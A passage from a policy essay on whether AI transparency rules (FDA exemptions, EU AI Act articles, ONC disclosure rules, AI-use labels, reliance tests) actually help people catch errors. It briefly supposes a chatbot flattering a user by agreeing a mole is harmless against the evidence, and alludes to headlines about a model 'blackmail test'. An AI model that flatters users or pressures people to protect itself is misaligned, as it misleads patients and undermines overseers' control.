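The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by stating what the software is for and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including the patients in their data and the results of clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out anything missing. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

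These limits fit the evidence fairly well, since explanations help most when people have the knowledge and time to check them. But the test concerns whether clinicians could review a recommendation, and barely addresses whether they catch mistakes. The radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw short answers. The FDA recognizes the danger of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, and says developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. This leaves developers a lot of room to decide what to measure.

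The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which is in the same government department as the FDA, doubts that clinicians read this kind of information. ONC runs the health-record rule, whose 31 facts overlap heavily with the FDA's list. When it proposed dropping the 31 facts, ONC wrote that most clinical users "lack the time or technical background" to engage with them, according to a letter of protest from the California Department of Justice (2026). The two positions are legally compatible because the 2016 act depends on what the software is intended to allow. But if ONC is right about clinicians, the review that justifies the FDA's exemption often doesn't happen.

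The FDA gives no such exemption to software that analyzes images or advises patients directly. A phone picture of a mole becomes a medical image once software analyzes it for a medical purpose, so the maker of a mole-checking app can't avoid regulation by having the app explain its answer with a description of the mole's edges. This rule is sensible because laypeople in the dermatology experiment accepted more wrong answers when they read written explanations. General chatbots are a harder case because whether software is a device depends on its intended use, and a company can state that its chatbot isn't for diagnosis while knowing that many people use it that way.

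Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require the maker of a high-risk system to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Awareness may not be enough, because many of the students who argued with GPT-4.5 rated it unreliable and still switched to its answers. The EU has also weakened a related duty to train staff. Organizations originally had to ensure that staff using AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

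Companies also let users read some of a model's reasoning, though no rule in the table requires this. Users can check a calculation or a quoted fact in that reasoning, and the experiments suggest that this helps when the check is quick. They can't use it to confirm how the model reached its answer, because they are often reading a summary written by another model.

### Labels that say AI was used

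Article 50 may be the only one of the four European rules that helps the woman with the mole. If the company doesn't sell its chatbot as a medical device, the chatbot probably isn't high-risk. Even if it is, the information required by Article 13 goes to "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal purposes. Under Article 50, the company must tell her that she is dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't have to tell her how often the system is wrong.

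The same article requires organizations to label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. They don't need a label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A health agency that reviews its AI-written text and takes editorial responsibility for it could therefore publish it without a label.

Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested what an agency might gain or lose by not disclosing its use of AI. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four messages from the CDC's Instagram account, one of them about melanoma. Some people saw a badge and caption stating that AI had generated or edited the messages. Others saw a statement that AI had not been involved, or no statement. A final group saw no label and, after reading all four messages, learned of supposed news reports that the CDC had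 been using AI for such messages and had decided not to disclose it.

Early labels lowered the messages' credibility slightly, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale where the average rating was 6.12. People who learned about the AI afterwards rated the CDC half a point less trustworthy than people who had seen a label from the start.

It is less clear whether early labels also damaged trust in the CDC. The paper reports that disclosure lowered the agency's trustworthiness by 0.18 points, but also concludes that early disclosure did not damage it. Both statements could be true if the 0.18 combines everyone who learned about the AI, early or late. In that case, if the groups were about the same size, the late group would account for nearly all of the loss.

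People who saw an early label also learned slightly less. The paper reports this as "17% less information retained", but the 17% is a fall in the odds of answering a question correctly. Participants got about 79% of the questions right on average, so this is a drop of roughly three percentage points. The labels had no measurable effect on how often people clicked for more information.

As far as the researchers knew, no AI had produced any of the messages, so the early label made people trust identical text less. The loss of trust after late discovery is easier to defend as warranted, because an agency that hides something gives people a reason to doubt its honesty. But those participants learned about the AI, the concealment and the press exposure at once, so the experiment can't show how much the timing alone mattered.

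*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people and organizations that use AI in their work. Disclosing AI use reduced trust, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. Students, for example, trusted a professor about 16% less if the professor admitted using AI for grading. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to a feeling that using AI for such work isn't quite legitimate. People who liked technology or thought AI accurate reacted less strongly.

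These results suggest that organizations have an incentive to hide their use of AI. If admitting it reduces trust by *d* and being exposed reduces trust by a larger amount *e*, hiding it preserves more trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below *d*/*e*. For example, if exposure reduced trust three times as much as admission, hiding would preserve more trust on average whenever the chance of exposure was less than one in three. A legal duty to label AI use adds a penalty for hiding it and spares honest organizations from being the only ones with a label.

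More informative labels might reduce readers' negative reactions to disclosed AI use. Long and colleagues found that "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI", but they cite an earlier study in which a label's negative effects disappeared once people read that AI had only helped with drafting or clarity. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Transparency around using AI needs to be specific to maintain trust* describes an experiment in which 1,483 people read AI-generated news articles. A label made them trust the publisher less, though they thought the articles just as accurate and fair. Adding a list of the sources the AI had used offset the loss of trust, and such a list also gives readers something to check.

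Long's messages were all accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels help people notice errors. There is little reason to expect that they do, because right and wrong answers carry the same label. An auditor also can't judge from the label how good the system is. The better argument for Article 50 is that people are entitled to know whether they are confiding in a machine, even if knowing doesn't improve their decisions.

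### Letting an expert audit a system

The best-known critics of disclosure laws, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), that such a law works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read it, understand it and use it. People rarely do their part, because a single disclosure is often too long to absorb and there are far too many of them. Shortening them doesn't solve the problem, because a short account of a complicated subject leaves out things that matter. They also worry that lawmakers choose disclosure because it is cheap and looks like action, and then neglect rules that would protect people better.

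In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked about 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the license agreement. Most who opened it left too quickly to have read much.

ONC has applied much the same argument to AI. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to tell users who developed and paid for a predictive tool, what it is for, what data it learned from, how well it works and what its known risks are. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to have access to a plain-language version on screen or through a link. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the new rule removes the disclosure requirement, along with a duty to manage the tools'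 risks. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, so the old requirement remains in force for about three more weeks.

ONC argued that there was no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" ever opening one of these descriptions. This doesn't prove much, since nobody seems to have collected such evidence, but doctors on a busy ward plausibly don't stop to read about training data.

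Supporters of the rule reply that doctors were never the main readers. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the descriptions, and some pointed out that hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety teams rely on them. A team that turns down a bad tool protects thousands of patients who have never heard of the description. Journalists and researchers can also protect the public by reading documents that few others read.

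This is a good answer to the objection that ordinary people don't read, but it supports a different kind of disclosure, because a document simple enough for everyone is unlikely to contain what a specialist needs. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) suggests keeping ONC's descriptions but requiring them in machine-readable form, with a record of each version, so that hospitals, insurers and accreditors can keep checking them.

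Experts have found faults that no user could have seen in a single answer. California's letter describes a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors of a program that selected patients for extra care. The program used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of need. Black patients tended to have less access to care and therefore cost less, so the program underestimated how ill they were. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have noticed this, but a reviewer who knew that the program predicted costs could have asked whether cost was the right measure.

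The letter also cites a 2021 study by Andrew Wong and co-authors, who tested a widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on the records of a Michigan hospital system. The alarm scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. The researchers could compare their result with the developer's figure, but they needed the hospital's records to find the problem. An auditor with only the developer's description would have thought the alarm much better than it was.

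It is harder to show that hospitals use the descriptions they get. In an inquiry that began in 2022, many hospitals told California's attorney general that they relied on vendors' assurances that a tool was fair and had little insight into how it worked. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. But the coalition promotes model cards and surveyed its own members, and respondents who value transparency may not read the descriptions they get.

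Records of how a system performs in use may be more valuable than a description of how its maker built it. Nonalgorithmic reports on a trial in which Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, used AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84%. Clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). These were not all necessarily mistakes by the AI, because a cautious system might pass doubtful cases to a person on purpose. But the figure shows how much human review mattered. The public learned such details only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

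Article 13 of the AI Act will require similar information for high-risk systems in Europe, including their accuracy, the circumstances in which they may cause harm, and how to collect records of their use. It also requires enough transparency for organizations to interpret a system's output, but it covers the system's ability to explain that output only "where applicable". It doesn't oblige a hospital to attach a paragraph of reasons to every diagnosis, although Khanna and colleagues criticize the Act for mandating explanations. Article 13 fits the evidence much better as a rule about auditing than as a rule about explaining each answer.

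AI companies also publish documents that outsiders can use to check their models.

| Document | Who mostly reads it | What they can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Researchers, journalists, business customers | Results on the tests the company ran | How the model does on tests the company didn't choose |
| Behavior specification | Researchers, developers, critics | Whether a particular answer breaks the company's own rules | How often the model breaks them |
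| Visible reasoning | Users | Facts and steps in one answer | Whether those steps produced the answer |

A behavior specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, sets out how a company wants its models to act. Suppose a chatbot agrees with the woman's husband that her mole is harmless, despite the evidence in the photograph. Without a specification, the company could defend this as tact. If a specification prohibits flattering users or repeating their views back to them, critics can show that the answer fails the company's own standard. They would still need to run their own tests to find out how common such answers are.

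A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to disclose some of what system cards contain, but it concentrates on catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons. A system card may also include scores on medical questions, but it is unlikely to give the figure the woman needs, which is how often the model misses melanomas in ordinary phone photographs. She could rely on others to read the card for her, but the headlines about the blackmail test show how much of a result can be lost before it reaches the public.

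### Giving someone grounds to contest a decision

Article 86 fits the case of the man whose loan application failed because his credit file included a stranger's debts. It applies when an organization uses a high-risk system from the Act's list to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, and the person affected thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Most medical devices are high-risk for a reason other than being on the list, so the article generally wouldn't cover a diagnosis.

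It is unclear whether he can use Article 86 yet. The EU did not postpone the article itself, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU did postpone the rules that define them. A lender could therefore argue that he cannot use it until December 2027.

European data protection law gives people a right to information about fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

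This is close to what the man needs to dispute the decision. It also suggests how a regulator could check whether the lender's explanation is faithful, by asking the lender to rerun the application without the debts. If the model still rejected him, the debts were not the whole reason.

Evidence from credit reporting suggests that people can correct mistakes when they see the facts behind a decision. In a US Federal Trade Commission study reported to Congress in 2012, 1,001 people checked their credit files with a researcher's help. About one in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after they disputed it, and about one in 20 had a correction large enough that they might have been offered better loan terms. People without a researcher's help might have found fewer errors. Because the study concerned credit files rather than explanations by AI models, it provides clearer support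 for showing people the facts about themselves than for explaining a model's reasoning to them.

An explanation for this purpose succeeds if it helps people tell whether they have a good case, so that those who don't can stop wasting time. It doesn't have to make anyone trust the lender. The experiments on following advice therefore have little bearing on Article 86, and they don't justify a company refusing to give people reasons. Article 86 also doesn't make it safe to show the same reasons to the loan officer before she decides, because she might accept a wrong recommendation that she would otherwise have questioned.

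### A reliance test before release

Before releasing explanations, companies could test how they affect users' reliance on the system's advice. In a simple reliance test, people would see a mixture of right and wrong advice from the actual system, and a randomly chosen half would also see its explanations. The company would then report how often each group followed the right advice and how often it followed the wrong advice. Khanna's experiment with medical students was close to this, and Khanna and colleagues want regulators to require such randomized trials instead of particular forms of transparency.

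Participants in the mole chatbot's test should be laypeople, because they will be the ones using it. The test should use moles with confirmed diagnoses and mistakes the chatbot really made, since invented mistakes may be too easy to spot. If the company also wants to sell the chatbot to clinics, it should test clinicians separately, because an average over both groups could hide a benefit to clinicians and a harm to laypeople.

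Suppose users follow 30% of the chatbot's wrong advice when it comes without an explanation, and the company wants the test to detect a rise to 35% when it comes with one. By the usual statistical standards, each group would need to make about 1,400 decisions on wrong advice. If each person saw five pieces of wrong advice, that would mean about 280 people per group, and somewhat more because the same person's decisions tend to be similar. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take only about 70 people per group.

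Accurate systems are harder to test. If the chatbot is wrong about one mole in 20, a participant would have to judge 100 moles to see five mistakes. The testers could include more mistakes than usual, but participants who noticed might become warier than real users. Withholding the right answers until the end would probably limit this, as it did for the students who argued with GPT-4.5.

If explanations led people to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, the company could fairly claim that they help users judge its answers. If explanations made people accept right and wrong advice more often by the same amount, a company with a very accurate chatbot might still have reason to include them, but it would need to provide evidence of that accuracy and shouldn't advertise the explanations as a safeguard. Regulators could use the results too. The FDA could ask for them before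 accepting that an explanation lets clinicians review a recommendation independently, and the EU could write the test into the standards for Article 14, which companies now have at least another year to prepare for.

The results might also show when to leave explanations out. Khanna and colleagues estimate that explaining every AI diagnosis worldwide would be worth $1.82 billion a year, and that explaining only to less competent doctors would be worth $2.59 billion. They assume 500 million diagnoses a year and a cost of $11,000 per error, and they extrapolate from the answers of students at one Chinese hospital to doctors everywhere. The idea of explaining selectively is more useful than the figures, but a hospital would have to decide which of its doctors were less competent, and some doctors would object to being denied explanations.

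A reliance test has other limits. Companies change their models often, and each change could alter the explanations, so the test would have to be repeated. Small developers may not be able to afford that. Any company could choose easy cases to get a good result, so an outside body would have to pick the cases. A general chatbot answers questions on too many subjects to test them all, but testers could start with the questions where following a wrong answer does the most harm, such as whether a mole needs a doctor.
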